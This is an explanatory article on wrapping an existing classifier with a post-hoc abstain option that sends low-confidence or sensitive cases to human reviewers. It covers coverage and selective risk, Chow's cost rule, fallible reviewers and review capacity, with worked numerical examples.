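# Adding an abstain option to an existing classifier so that people decide the hard cases

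## What does it mean to add an abstain option to an existing classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as "spam" or "not spam", or a handwritten digit as one of the ten numerals. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. After training, they return an answer for every input, even when that answer is little better than a guess. An abstain option (called a reject option in older papers) is a second rule that determines, for each case, whether the system uses the classifier's answer or withholds it. In deferral, a person decides the cases on which the system abstains. The option is post-hoc when engineers add it after training without changing the classifier's parameters, and the unchanged model is called the base classifier.

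Developers often add an abstain option when a model is good but not good enough for its application. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) describes a developer whose classifier still falls short after long work. Without an abstain option, the developer would have to deploy an underperforming model or none at all. The option lets the organisation run the model on every input, use the answers with the highest confidence, and handle the rest as though it had never deployed the model, for instance by giving them to a specialist. In an example from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a diagnostic model that cannot tell a benign tumour from a malignant one can flag the case for a radiologist.

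### From a scan to a confidence score

Take a base classifier that sorts medical scans into two classes, normal and suspicious. For each scan the network computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale, but a larger logit counts more strongly for its class. Suppose that one scan gets a logit of 2.0 for normal and 0.5 for suspicious. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

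pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. The scan gets a softmax probability of 0.82 for normal and 0.18 for suspicious. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, so it returns "normal". It also returns "normal" for a second scan, with logits of 4.1 and −0.9, but with a softmax probability of 0.99. A system without an abstain option handles both scans the same way.

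An abstain option uses the difference by giving each prediction a confidence score and ranking predictions from most to least trusted. The most common score is the largest softmax probability, which is 0.82 for the first scan and 0.99 for the second, though other functions of the logits can sometimes rank predictions better.

A score of 0.82 means an 82% chance that the scan really is normal only if the classifier is calibrated, so that answers with 82% confidence are right 82% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. This matters less for the abstain option because, as *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out, a score only has to put predictions in a sensible order. If every score were too high by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount would keep exactly the same cases.

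### The selective classifier, coverage and risk

A selective classifier is a pair of functions (h, g). The base classifier is h, so h(x) is the predicted class for case x, and g(x) is the confidence score of that prediction. Together with a threshold t they give a simple rule:

- if g(x) ≥ t, the system uses h(x);
- if g(x) < t, the system abstains and a person decides the case.

With t = 0.9, the second scan goes out as normal and the first goes to a radiologist. (Notation varies. Geifman and El-Yaniv fold the threshold into g, which then takes only the values 1 and 0.)

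In a two-class task, a confidence threshold of 0.9 is equivalent to two cut-offs on the probability of "suspicious". The system returns "normal" at 0.1 or below and "suspicious" at 0.9 or above, and a person decides everything between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) starts from this form and lets the two cut-offs move separately. A hospital could then require more certainty to clear a scan than to flag one.

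Two quantities describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself:

φ(h, g) = P[g(x) ≥ t]

The deferral rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the classifier decides:

R(h, g) = E[ℓ(h(x), y) | g(x) ≥ t]

Here y is the correct class, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. "Risk" is therefore only an error rate and doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Coverage and selective risk are easy to estimate from held-out data, which are labelled cases that the developers did not use in training. Coverage is the fraction of these cases that are at or above the threshold, and selective risk is the fraction of those at or above the threshold that the classifier gets wrong.

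Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. At the right-hand end of the curve, where coverage is 100%, selective risk equals the error rate of the base classifier without an abstain option. Moving left along the curve means handing more cases to people.

The curve does not have to fall as the classifier abstains more. Cattelan and Silva plotted it for classifiers of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. One of them, ViT-L/16-384, reached a 2% error rate when it kept 61.9% of the images. Another, EfficientNet-V2-XL, did not get below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage its error rate rose as the threshold went up. EfficientNet-V2-XL is an accurate classifier, but it did poorly here because its score ranked some wrong answers among the most trusted.

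### A thousand cases

Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its developers sort the cases by confidence score and set the threshold so that the system decides only the 700 with the highest scores.

| Group | Cases | Model's errors | Error rate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | 700 | 14 | 2% | The classifier |
| Score below the threshold | 300 | 66 | 22% | A person |
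| All cases | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | |

Coverage is 70%, the deferral rate is 30%, and selective risk is 14/700, or 2%. The model's risk-coverage curve therefore passes through 8% risk at full coverage and 2% risk at 70% coverage.

Whether a 2% error rate is good depends on what the score could have achieved. A score that ranked the cases at random would leave the error rate at 8%, so the top 700 would contain about 56 errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses a perfect ordering as its benchmark, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. If a model has accuracy a on all cases, a perfect ordering gives an accuracy of 100% at any coverage up to a, and of a divided by coverage beyond that point. Here a is 92%, so a perfect score would let the system keep 920 cases without an error and defer only the 80 mistakes. The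 actual score leaves 14 errors among the 700, so it is useful but some way from ideal.

Those 14 are confident errors, meaning wrong predictions with scores above the threshold. The wrapper does not correct them or send them to a person.

The 2% error rate covers only the 700 cases the classifier decides. If people make m mistakes on the 300 deferred cases, the overall error rate is (14 + m)/1,000. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers in their calculations, so m is zero and the overall rate is 1.4%. If the reviewers make 66 mistakes, the overall rate is back at 8%, and the organisation has also paid for 300 human decisions.

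### The parts of a deployed wrapper

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) give a worked example outside medicine in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their base classifier uses weather and river measurements to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon, on a given day. A wrapper then sends some days to an expert, so a case passes through the same sequence of parts as it would in a hospital.

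The case first goes to the frozen base classifier, which returns its usual output. The wrapper only needs to be able to run the model, so the type of model matters little. Yu and colleagues used an ensemble of decision-tree methods that was 92.7% accurate on 1,208 test days, and kept it fixed throughout.

**The score.** Access matters most here, because different scores draw on different parts of the model.

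The least demanding methods need only the output of the last layer. They use the logits or softmax probabilities to compute scores such as the largest probability or the margin between the top two classes. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting misclassifications, calls this setting "totally black box". Its "partially black box" setting also allows small perturbations of the input, which require the builder to pass gradients back through the network. Other methods need more access. Some train a second, smaller model on the network's internal features to predict whether the base classifier is right. Rabanser's method compares the predictions of intermediate versions of the model saved during training, so only someone who kept those versions can use it.

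If a vendor's product returns only the predicted class, the builder can train a separate model on the raw inputs, using held-out cases where the builder knows whether the base classifier was right. Yu and colleagues tested a rejector based on raw measurements. Given one wrong and one right prediction at random, it ranked the wrong one as riskier 86.1% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the classifier's own confidence. The gap is small, but their inputs are a short list of daily measurements, and spotting a classifier's likely mistakes from the pixels of a scan is harder.

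Learning a score from past errors also requires enough of them. The 488 days that Yu and colleagues had set aside contained too few, so they had to add 707 more, for which they refitted the models on earlier dates only. The resulting 1,195 days had an error rate of 8.2%, or roughly a hundred errors.

To set the threshold, the builder needs scores and correct labels for a set of held-out cases, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. The held-out cases should resemble those the system will be used on. For this reason, Yu and colleagues split their data by date, training on the years before 2011, calibrating on 2011 to 2014 and testing on 2015 onwards.

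Cases below the threshold go to people, who need to see the case and have enough time to decide it. The number of cases they receive depends on the threshold and the mix of incoming cases. On the Columbia River data, a rule based on plain confidence sent 31.0% of the test days to the expert, and a rule based on a learned risk score sent 44.0%. If reviewers have a fixed capacity, the builder can set the threshold to match it. Yu and colleagues describe a variant that ranks cases by the expected benefit of review and defers only as many as the budget allows.

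In Yu and colleagues' procedure, the system records a routing variable for every case, 1 if it goes to the expert and 0 if not, along with the final decision. A fuller record would add the score, the current threshold and the model version. None of this requires access to the model's internals. An organisation can calculate its coverage on any day from the routing variable alone, but not its selective risk, because no person has looked at the cases that the classifier kept.

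### Neighbouring designs

A post-hoc abstain option is easy to confuse with several other arrangements that combine a classifier with human judgement or with a way of refusing inputs.

In many workplaces a person reviews every output of the model before anyone acts on it. Coverage is then zero, however good the model is. In the 1,000-case example, a reviewer would have a chance to catch all 14 confident errors but would also have to check the 686 cases that the model had got right with high confidence. The abstain option saves the work of reviewing these 700 cases but gives up the chance to catch the 14 errors. A wrapper can also end up sending every case to a person without anyone planning it. When Yu and colleagues moved their system from the Columbia River to ten other river stations, its safety check flagged every case, and the expert had to decide them all.

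A model can also learn to abstain during training. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this an integrated rejector. "Reject" is one more possible output of a single model, and developers optimise prediction and rejection together. They call a rejector added afterwards a dependent rejector, since it works from the output of an existing predictor. Integration may improve performance because prediction and rejection can adapt to each other, but it requires building and training a new model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that retraining modern pretrained models can be prohibitively expensive.

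The same paper also distinguishes learning to reject from learning to defer, either of which can be trained or post-hoc. In learning to reject, the rule doesn't depend on who will receive the case, whereas in learning to defer it also takes into account how well that person or system is likely to do. A plain confidence threshold counts as learning to reject, even when an organisation uses it to send cases to people.

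Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous case is of a familiar kind but lies where the classes overlap, such as a scan with a faint shadow that could be scar tissue or a tumour. A novel case differs from anything in the training data, such as a scan of the wrong body part or an image from a broken sensor. A novelty detector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, so it doesn't need the classifier's output. A confidence threshold can miss novel cases, because a classifier may return a softmax probability of 0.99 for an image unlike any in its training data.

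Builders can use both, as Yu and colleagues did. The safety check that flagged every case at the new stations was a novelty detector. It measured how far each day's readings were from the training data, and beyond a set distance it raised the estimated probability of error to at least one half. This guards against one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build and test a system and those it handles in use. It misses another form, in which the inputs resemble the training data but their relation to the correct answer has changed. The detector also can't identify which of the flagged cases the classifier would get wrong, so it can't replace a ranking.

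### From magnetic ink to deep networks

C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, described a classifier with an abstain option in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). The system read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so the design had a rejection channel as well as one channel for each character. It chose among them to make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. The paper and Chow's 1970 sequel are reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala.

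Chow's 1970 paper put the rule in the form that later work took over. The system accepts the most probable class if its probability, given the observed pattern, is at least 1 − t, and otherwise sends the pattern for "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". Chow linked the value of t to the costs of errors and rejections. (Chow's t is a tolerance for error, so it runs in the opposite direction to the confidence threshold above.)

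Chow also saw that the exchange between errors and rejects is "seldom one for one", because the system withholds some answers that would have been right. In the 1,000-case example, the system withholds 234 correct answers to intercept 66 wrong ones.

The difficulty with the record, that it shows rejections but not errors, was familiar to Chow too. A machine can count its rejects automatically, whereas finding its errors usually takes human inspection. Chow's answer was a formula that derives the error rate E from the reject rate R:

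E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

The classifier misclassifies patterns exactly on the boundary between acceptance and rejection at threshold s with probability s. Multiplying the share of patterns at each threshold by s, and adding up the results from the strictest threshold to the one in use, gives the total error without checking any answers. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If a network is overconfident, the formula underestimates the error.

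Researchers began adding a reject option to neural networks in the late 1980s, in systems that read US postal codes. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) reported a system that rejected a small percentage of digits as unclassifiable. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, printed in 1990) described a better-known system, which Cattelan and Silva regard as apparently the earliest real application of a post-hoc rule that uses only a network's outputs. The network had ten output units, one per digit. The system accepted an answer only if the most active unit was above one threshold, the second most active was below another, and the difference between the two was large enough.

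Le Cun and colleagues' network misread 3.4% of 2,707 test characters when it could not reject any. To bring the error rate down to 1%, it had to reject 5.7% of them, or 9% when the test included only handwritten digits. They disclosed that they had chosen the rejection thresholds on the test set itself, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. About half of the errors came from faulty separation of neighbouring digits, which happened before the characters reached the network, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the data.

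Deep networks then transformed image recognition, largely without a reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet considered one for them. They expected the best results from training the classifier and rejection rule together, but as a first step they used an already trained network and abstained when its largest softmax probability fell below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the original network misclassified about 6.5% of images. With a target error rate of 1%, the selective classifier answered on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, it answered on almost 60% of images with a 2% error rate, where an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the network's top five.

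Geifman and El-Yaniv's method has the user specify a tolerable error rate. With earlier rules for neural networks, as with Chow's, the user had to specify one penalty for an error and another for a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued that meaningful penalties are often hard to specify, and gave the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands control to the driver.

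## When is it better to hand a case to a person?

A handover reduces harm when the person's decision, counting the effort of obtaining it, is likely to do less damage than the model's answer. An organisation that picks a threshold assumes, knowingly or not, how much worse an error is than a review. In high-stakes settings this comparison usually favours deferral, because a missed tumour can kill a patient and a second reading takes a radiologist a few minutes. Some errors also cannot be undone by correcting the record later. Hendrickx and colleagues give the severe consequences of mistakes as the reason for letting a model abstain.

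The person may also know, or be able to find out, something that the model doesn't know. For example, a doctor can examine the patient, and a caseworker can phone the applicant. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that an expert may see information that privacy rules keep from the model. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, add that some knowledge comes from long experience or is hard to record as data.

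Deferral is also fairly safe to introduce, because the old procedure still exists. A hospital whose radiologists read every scan last year can have them read the deferred scans this year, and those patients get the care they would have had anyway, perhaps with some delay. Adding deferral post hoc also helps if the reviewers are suddenly unavailable, because the unchanged base classifier can still give its ordinary answer. Leitão and colleagues warn that a classifier trained jointly with its deferral rule may be useless on the cases it learned to defer. Both protections depend on upkeep, and a hospital that lets its radiologists go can't return to the old procedure.

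### Chow's rule and the fallible reviewer

Let q be the probability that the model is wrong on a case, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. If the system uses the model's answer, the expected cost is qL. If it defers to a person who is always right, the cost is r. Deferral is cheaper when qL > r, or

q > r/L

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the two sides are equal, both choices have the same expected cost. In a two-class task with accurate model probabilities, q, the probability that the model is wrong, is never above one half, because the model would otherwise pick the other class. A review that costs more than half as much as an error is therefore never worthwhile.

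People make mistakes too. If the person errs with probability e, and a human error costs as much as a machine error, deferral costs r + eL. The rule becomes

q > r/L + e

Suppose an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and reviewers err on 5% of cases. If reviewers were perfect, the system should defer whenever the model's error probability exceeds 2%. Because they sometimes err, a deferral has an expected cost of 20 + 50 = 70, so the system should defer only when the model's error probability exceeds 7%. This lowers the confidence threshold from 98% to 93%. The system should use the model's answer at an error probability of 6%, where the answer's expected cost is 60, and defer at 10%, where it is 100.

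In this example, the reviewer's error rate affects the cut-off more than the reviewer's pay does. Halving the price of a review would lower the cut-off by one percentage point, while halving the human error rate would lower it by two and a half. The price matters even less when the stakes are higher, because r/L shrinks towards zero as L grows and the rule approaches q > e. Under this rule, a case should go to a person only if the model is more likely to be wrong than the person, no matter how serious an error would be.

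An organisation may be unable to put errors and reviews on one scale, for instance when errors harm people's health and reviews cost money. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared three ways of stating the problem: minimise the combined loss from errors and reviews, let the classifier decide as many cases as possible within a target error rate, or minimise its errors while it decides a target share of cases. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on the expected loss of each prediction. With the two targets, the system may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. A target error rate therefore also implies how many reviews one error is worth. If meeting the target means deferring every case with an error probability above 1%, and reviewers are perfect, the organisation is treating one error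 as equal to 100 reviews.

The cost formula needs more accurate probabilities than ranking does, because a cut-off of 7% refers to a real error rate. If the model reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 88% right, the system will keep them although their error rate is 12%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Another remedy is to search for the thresholds that minimise total cost on real cases instead of calculating them from the formula. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reviews earlier work that takes this approach.

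### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

In screening for a disease, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose that a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 5 and a deferral to a perfect reviewer costs 1. If p is the probability of disease, the three possible actions have these expected costs:

- answering "no disease" costs 100p;
- answering "disease" costs 5(1 − p);
- deferring costs 1.

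Deferring is better than predicting "no disease" when 100p > 1, which means p is above 0.01. It is better than predicting "disease" when 5(1 − p) > 1, which means p is below 0.8. The system should therefore defer every case with p between 0.01 and 0.8.

A single threshold on confidence can't reproduce this band, because the system should defer at p = 0.02, where the model is 98% confident that the patient is healthy, but act on the model's answer at p = 0.85, where it is only 85% confident that the patient is ill. Without an abstain option, the best policy would be a single cut-off at p = 5/105 (about 0.048), near the lower end of the band. If a deferral costs more than about 4.8, the band disappears, because one of the two automatic answers always has a lower expected cost.

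With equal error costs the band is symmetric, and the two cut-offs are c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the system then only has to place each case on the correct side of each cut-off. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. This helps when the cut-offs are moderate. In the disease example, however, the model has to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from a risk of 2%, and a builder needs many held-out cases to check probabilities that small.

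Human error narrows the band in which deferral is the better choice. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds to the review cost the human error rate multiplied by the cost of whichever error the person would make. If the reviewer in the disease example misses 10% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones, a deferral costs 1 + 10p + 0.5(1 − p), and the band shrinks to between about 0.017 and 0.24. The lower end barely moves, but the upper end falls sharply because the reviewer will wrongly clear some patients who are probably ill. At p = 0.5, answering "disease" costs 2.5, while asking the reviewer costs 6.25.

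Singh and colleagues tested deferral on 15 public datasets in which the class that is costlier to miss is also the rarer one, including card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. For each case, their system identifies the classes it can't rule out, and defers to a person unless exactly one is left. With a miss costing 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, the average cost per case was 0.313, compared with 0.510 for the best single cut-off without review. The savings varied widely between datasets. They were 13.6% on Taiwanese credit-card defaults and 65.3% on failures of truck air-pressure systems, where 34.1% of cases went to technicians.

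They also calculated a break-even price for a review by dividing the reduction in error costs by the share of cases deferred. This price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. With simulated human mistakes, deferring cases lowered costs only when people erred on fewer than about 18% of cases. That limit is specific to their costs and datasets, but it shows that a plausible amount of human error can cancel the benefit.

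### The break-even point in the thousand cases

In the 1,000-case example, the classifier alone makes 80 errors. With the abstain option, it makes 14 errors on the cases it keeps, and the total depends on how many errors people make on the 300 it defers.

| Human error rate on deferred cases | Human errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 44 |
| 22% | 66 | 80 |
| 25% | 75 | 89 |

The break-even rate of 22% is the model's error rate on the deferred cases, and it falls once the cost of the reviews is included. At the earlier costs of 1,000 per error and 20 per review, 300 reviews cost as much as six errors, so deferring saves the organisation money only if people err on fewer than 20% of the cases.

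The relevant error rate is the reviewers' rate on deferred cases. Reviewers who err on 5% of an ordinary mix may do much worse on the 300 hardest cases if what confuses the model also confuses people. They may also work differently when a system selects their cases, so an error rate measured before deployment is only a first estimate.

Handing cases to people can reduce total errors even if the model would do better on some of those cases. Suppose the 300 cases consist of 100 just below the threshold, on which the model makes 6 errors, and 200 less certain ones, on which it makes 60. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would make 10 errors on the first group, four more than the model. If the system keeps those 100 cases, total errors fall from 44 to 40 and the reviewers have a third less work. The organisation should set the threshold by comparing the error rates of the reviewers and the model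 on the cases closest to it, where deferral helps least.

### When people are better at some cases than others

So far e has been one number, but some cases are easier for people than others, and these may not be the cases that are easy for the model. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) measured this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The researchers trained a neural network to decide from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient needed a specialist. Each test image had grades from several doctors working independently and a final grade that doctors had agreed on after discussion. The researchers took the final grade as correct and counted how often the network and the individual doctors differed from it.

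The network erred on about 4% of decisions and the doctors on about 5.5%, but the doctors were less likely to err than the network on about 5% of the images. Dividing the images between them brought the error rate down to about 3.5%, lower than with full automation.

Part of that gain came from shifting doctors' time to the images the network left to them. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of human gradings fixed, so every image the network decided alone freed a grading for another image. If the network decides half the images, each remaining image can have two doctors instead of one. A clinic that used the saved time to cut staff would lose this part of the benefit.

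The researchers ranked the images by the difference between the doctors' expected error and the network's. They used two small additional networks to predict these errors. Ranking by the main network's uncertainty alone also beat both full automation and doctors alone, but by less. Ranking by the true difference, which no working system could know, did considerably better than either method, so better predictions of who would be wrong could improve the results further.

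For a single case x, the rule is now

q(x) > r/L + e(x)

Take a blurred scan on which the model has a 30% chance of error and a radiologist 35%. Take a second scan, with a subtle sign that radiologists know well, on which the figures are 12% and 1%. With r/L at 2%, the system should keep the blurred scan and defer the other. A plain confidence threshold would always defer the blurred scan first. (For an image that neither can read, the best action may be the rescan that Chow listed beside manual inspection.)

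*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) proposes two ways to add this rule to a base model.

**Threshold correction** estimates both sides of the inequality. It estimates the base model's probability of error as one minus the model's largest class probability. A second estimate, ε(x), gives the probability that the expert will be wrong on the case. The system defers if the model's error probability exceeds ε(x) + c₀, where c₀ is the fixed cost of a consultation, the same quantity as r/L. To obtain ε(x), the builder trains a model to predict when the expert's decision will differ from the correct label, using cases that have both. If the cost of a review changes, the builder can change c₀ without retraining. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that the method's extra cost stays within a limit that grows with the average error in each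 of the two estimates.

The second method, **rejector training**, skips the separate probabilities and learns directly where the model's error rate exceeds the cost of the expert. The builder freezes the base model's outputs and trains one new function s(x), with the system deferring when s(x) is positive. Each training case contributes

c_model · φ(s(x)) + c_expert · φ(−s(x))

c_model is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and c_expert is c₀, plus 1 if the expert was wrong. The function φ is large for negative inputs and small for positive ones. Training therefore raises s(x), towards deferral, on cases the model got wrong and lowers it on cases where c_expert is large. With enough data, s(x) is positive exactly where the model's expected error exceeds the expected value of c_expert. Because c₀ is part of the training loss, changing it requires retraining s.

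Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods on photographs, with a specialist network as the expert, such as one trained only on pictures of dogs. Both methods beat earlier joint training methods at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few cases. Deferring by confidence alone did badly when the system deferred many cases, because it sent the dog specialist pictures of other things. Of the two methods, threshold correction did slightly better on the photographs, while rejector training did better on an artificial problem where the base model was too simple to estimate probabilities well.

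These results apply only partly to people. A radiologist's errors are probably harder to predict than those of a network trained only on dogs, which fails in a very regular way. Narasimhan and colleagues also trained their own base models, with an extra output for deferral. Someone adding an abstain option to a finished product would have to fit ε(x) as a separate model, which is closer to what Raghu and colleagues did.

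### When plain confidence is enough

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out when using more than the model's confidence helps. They studied cascades, in which a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same if the second decision-maker is a person. Confidence alone gives the best possible results when ranking cases by the model's error probability produces the same order as ranking them by the model's error probability minus the person's. This is true if the person is equally reliable on every case, or if the person's error rate rises with the model's but more slowly.

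Jitkrittum and colleagues ran experiments on three situations in which deferring to a second model based on the first model's confidence worked poorly. In the first, the second model was a dog specialist, and the confidence rule sent it the wrong pictures. When they trained the same network on all classes instead, a learned deferral rule barely improved on confidence. In the second, they gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, and the confidence rule wasted deferrals on images that neither model could classify. In the third, some classes were rare in training and common in testing. The larger model handled this change better than the smaller one, but the smaller model's confidence could not reflect that advantage.

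Learned rules can overfit. In one version of the dog experiment, the specialist had also seen 8% of the other images, so its mistakes were harder to predict. A learned rule then fitted its training data well but did poorly on new images, even though it was a very small network. If nothing in the case predicts when the person will err, the best estimate of e(x) is the average, and the rule becomes a confidence threshold again. A builder can reasonably start with a confidence threshold and move to a learned rule only if held-out cases show that reviewers' errors vary a good deal and follow a pattern.

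Many organisations don't have the data to tell when it is better to hand a case to a person. Leitão and colleagues describe fraud detection at online shops, where analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones on which the model is least certain. The analysts' past decisions show how well they do on those purchases but very little about how they would do on the other 95%. Using a model of the analysts to predict their decisions on the rest is unreliable because the two sets of purchases differ systematically. Some correct labels are also missing, because when an analyst declines a purchase, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. To model each analyst separately, the organisation would need several of them to review the same purchases, which uses up the analysts' time it is trying to save.

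CoDoC, a deferral system for medical imaging, learns from past cases that have both a clinician's reading and the model's. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that a builder can train good deferral rules with far fewer expert queries by choosing which queries to make. A simpler approach is to send reviewers a random sample of cases from across the classifier's full range of confidence.

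### Limited reviewer time

The cost rule treats each case separately and may defer more cases than the reviewers can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that Chow's 1957 paper covered a cap on the abstention rate as well as a fixed cost. A cap suits organisations that can't price a review but know how many they can do.

Under a cap, the system ranks cases by the expected benefit of a review, q(x) − e(x), and defers those with the highest benefit until the reviewers have no time left. Suppose the rule picks out 300 cases, reviewers have time for 200, and the last case they review has a benefit of 15 percentage points. The system then behaves as though a review cost 150 instead of 20. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every cap is equivalent to some cost per review. In this example, one more review would cost 20 and prevent an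 expected loss of nearly 150, so the organisation has too few reviewers.

Each additional review is worth less as review capacity grows. For a perfect reviewer and a calibrated two-class model, Muric and Minton give the value of reviewing a case as the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's predicted probability of one class. A review therefore prevents 0.5 errors on average at p = 0.5, but only 0.05 at p = 0.95. Many classifiers put most cases near 0 or 1, so reviewers quickly run out of cases where a review is valuable.

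A daily cap ignores how busy the reviewers are at a given moment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for the queue. It defers a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying other cases, so the threshold rises with the backlog. In this model, a queue of b cases costs hb(b + 1)/(2μ) to clear, where h is the cost of keeping one case waiting for one period and μ is the chance that the experts finish a case in that period. With h = 5 and μ = 0.5, the first case adds 10 to the waiting costs and the tenth adds 100. If a review costs 20, an error costs 1,000 and the experts are always right, as Saketos and colleagues assume, the error probability that justifies a deferral rises from about 3% with an empty queue to about 12% with nine cases waiting.

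One study used medical exam questions answered by a language model to test whether a system should consider the experts' queue when deciding whether to hand them a question. When the experts could finish each question before the next arrived, considering the queue made no difference. When they were slower, a system that ignored the queue had much higher costs.

Their system also had to learn how reliable the model was at each level of confidence, and it received the correct answer only for questions it deferred. If lucky early results make a level look more reliable than it is, the system stops deferring questions at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore start from a pessimistic estimate for each level and raise it only as expert answers come in, so the system defers more questions at first, when the organisation knows least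 about the model.

Heavy workloads can also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as changing with the number of cases a person has already handled, and keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit. In the 1,000-case example, suppose reviewers err on 10% of cases when they get 200 and on 15% when they get 300. Increasing deferrals from 200 to 300 then raises the total from 40 errors to 59, because the heavier workload raises their error rate on all 300 cases.

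Leitão and colleagues point out that if one analyst on a team is better than everyone else at everything, that analyst should get only the cases the others are most likely to get wrong. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers how to assign cases when each person or model has a long-run workload limit and the system has to learn their abilities as it goes.

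### Sensitive cases

Some organisations want a person to decide certain cases, such as benefit refusals, anything about a child, or steps that nobody can reverse, however confident the model is. A rule about the kind of case does this more directly than a confidence threshold. The system defers every case that matches a list and applies the ordinary threshold to the rest. The list can refer to facts in the file, such as the applicant's age, or to the model's answer. A benefits office might let the system grant claims automatically but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, which is a two-threshold rule with one of the automatic answers removed.

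The best technical argument for keeping a list of case types that always go to a person is that it doesn't depend on the confidence score. If the model is confident but wrong on a listed case, a person can still catch the error, which would otherwise go out without review. The list also keeps working when the model is badly calibrated or the incoming cases have changed. People affected by the decisions can know in advance which ones a person will make, and an auditor can check the routing record to confirm that a person made them. In some countries, the law requires a human decision for certain cases.

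High stakes alone are not enough reason to hand a case to a person. As errors become more serious (L grows), the cost rule approaches q > e, which means handing over a case only if the model is more likely to be wrong than the person. If the person is more likely to be wrong, higher stakes are a reason to use the model. Suppose that on a type of sensitive case the model errs 3% of the time and people err 5% of the time. Sending 1,000 such cases to people would produce 20 more wrong decisions, and the organisation would also pay for 1,000 reviews.

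A defender of the list can reply that machine and human errors aren't equally bad. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying machine errors by a weight. They mention that these errors may be harder to identify and correct, and that the people affected may prefer a human decision. With r/L at 2%, the weight would have to be above 7/3 (about 2.3) to justify deferral in this example. An organisation that writes down its weight lets others dispute it. It may believe that a wrongful refusal by a machine is more than twice as bad as one by a caseworker, who can at least listen to the applicant and explain the decision.

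The comparison of error rates may be unfair to people. If reviewers in a test get only the file given to the model, they can't ask a question or visit a home to learn more. Where that extra information matters, the 5% overstates their error rate, and the organisation should measure it again under working conditions before concluding that the model is better. It should also check the labels it treats as correct, since in decisions about benefits or child welfare they may only record what an earlier official decided.

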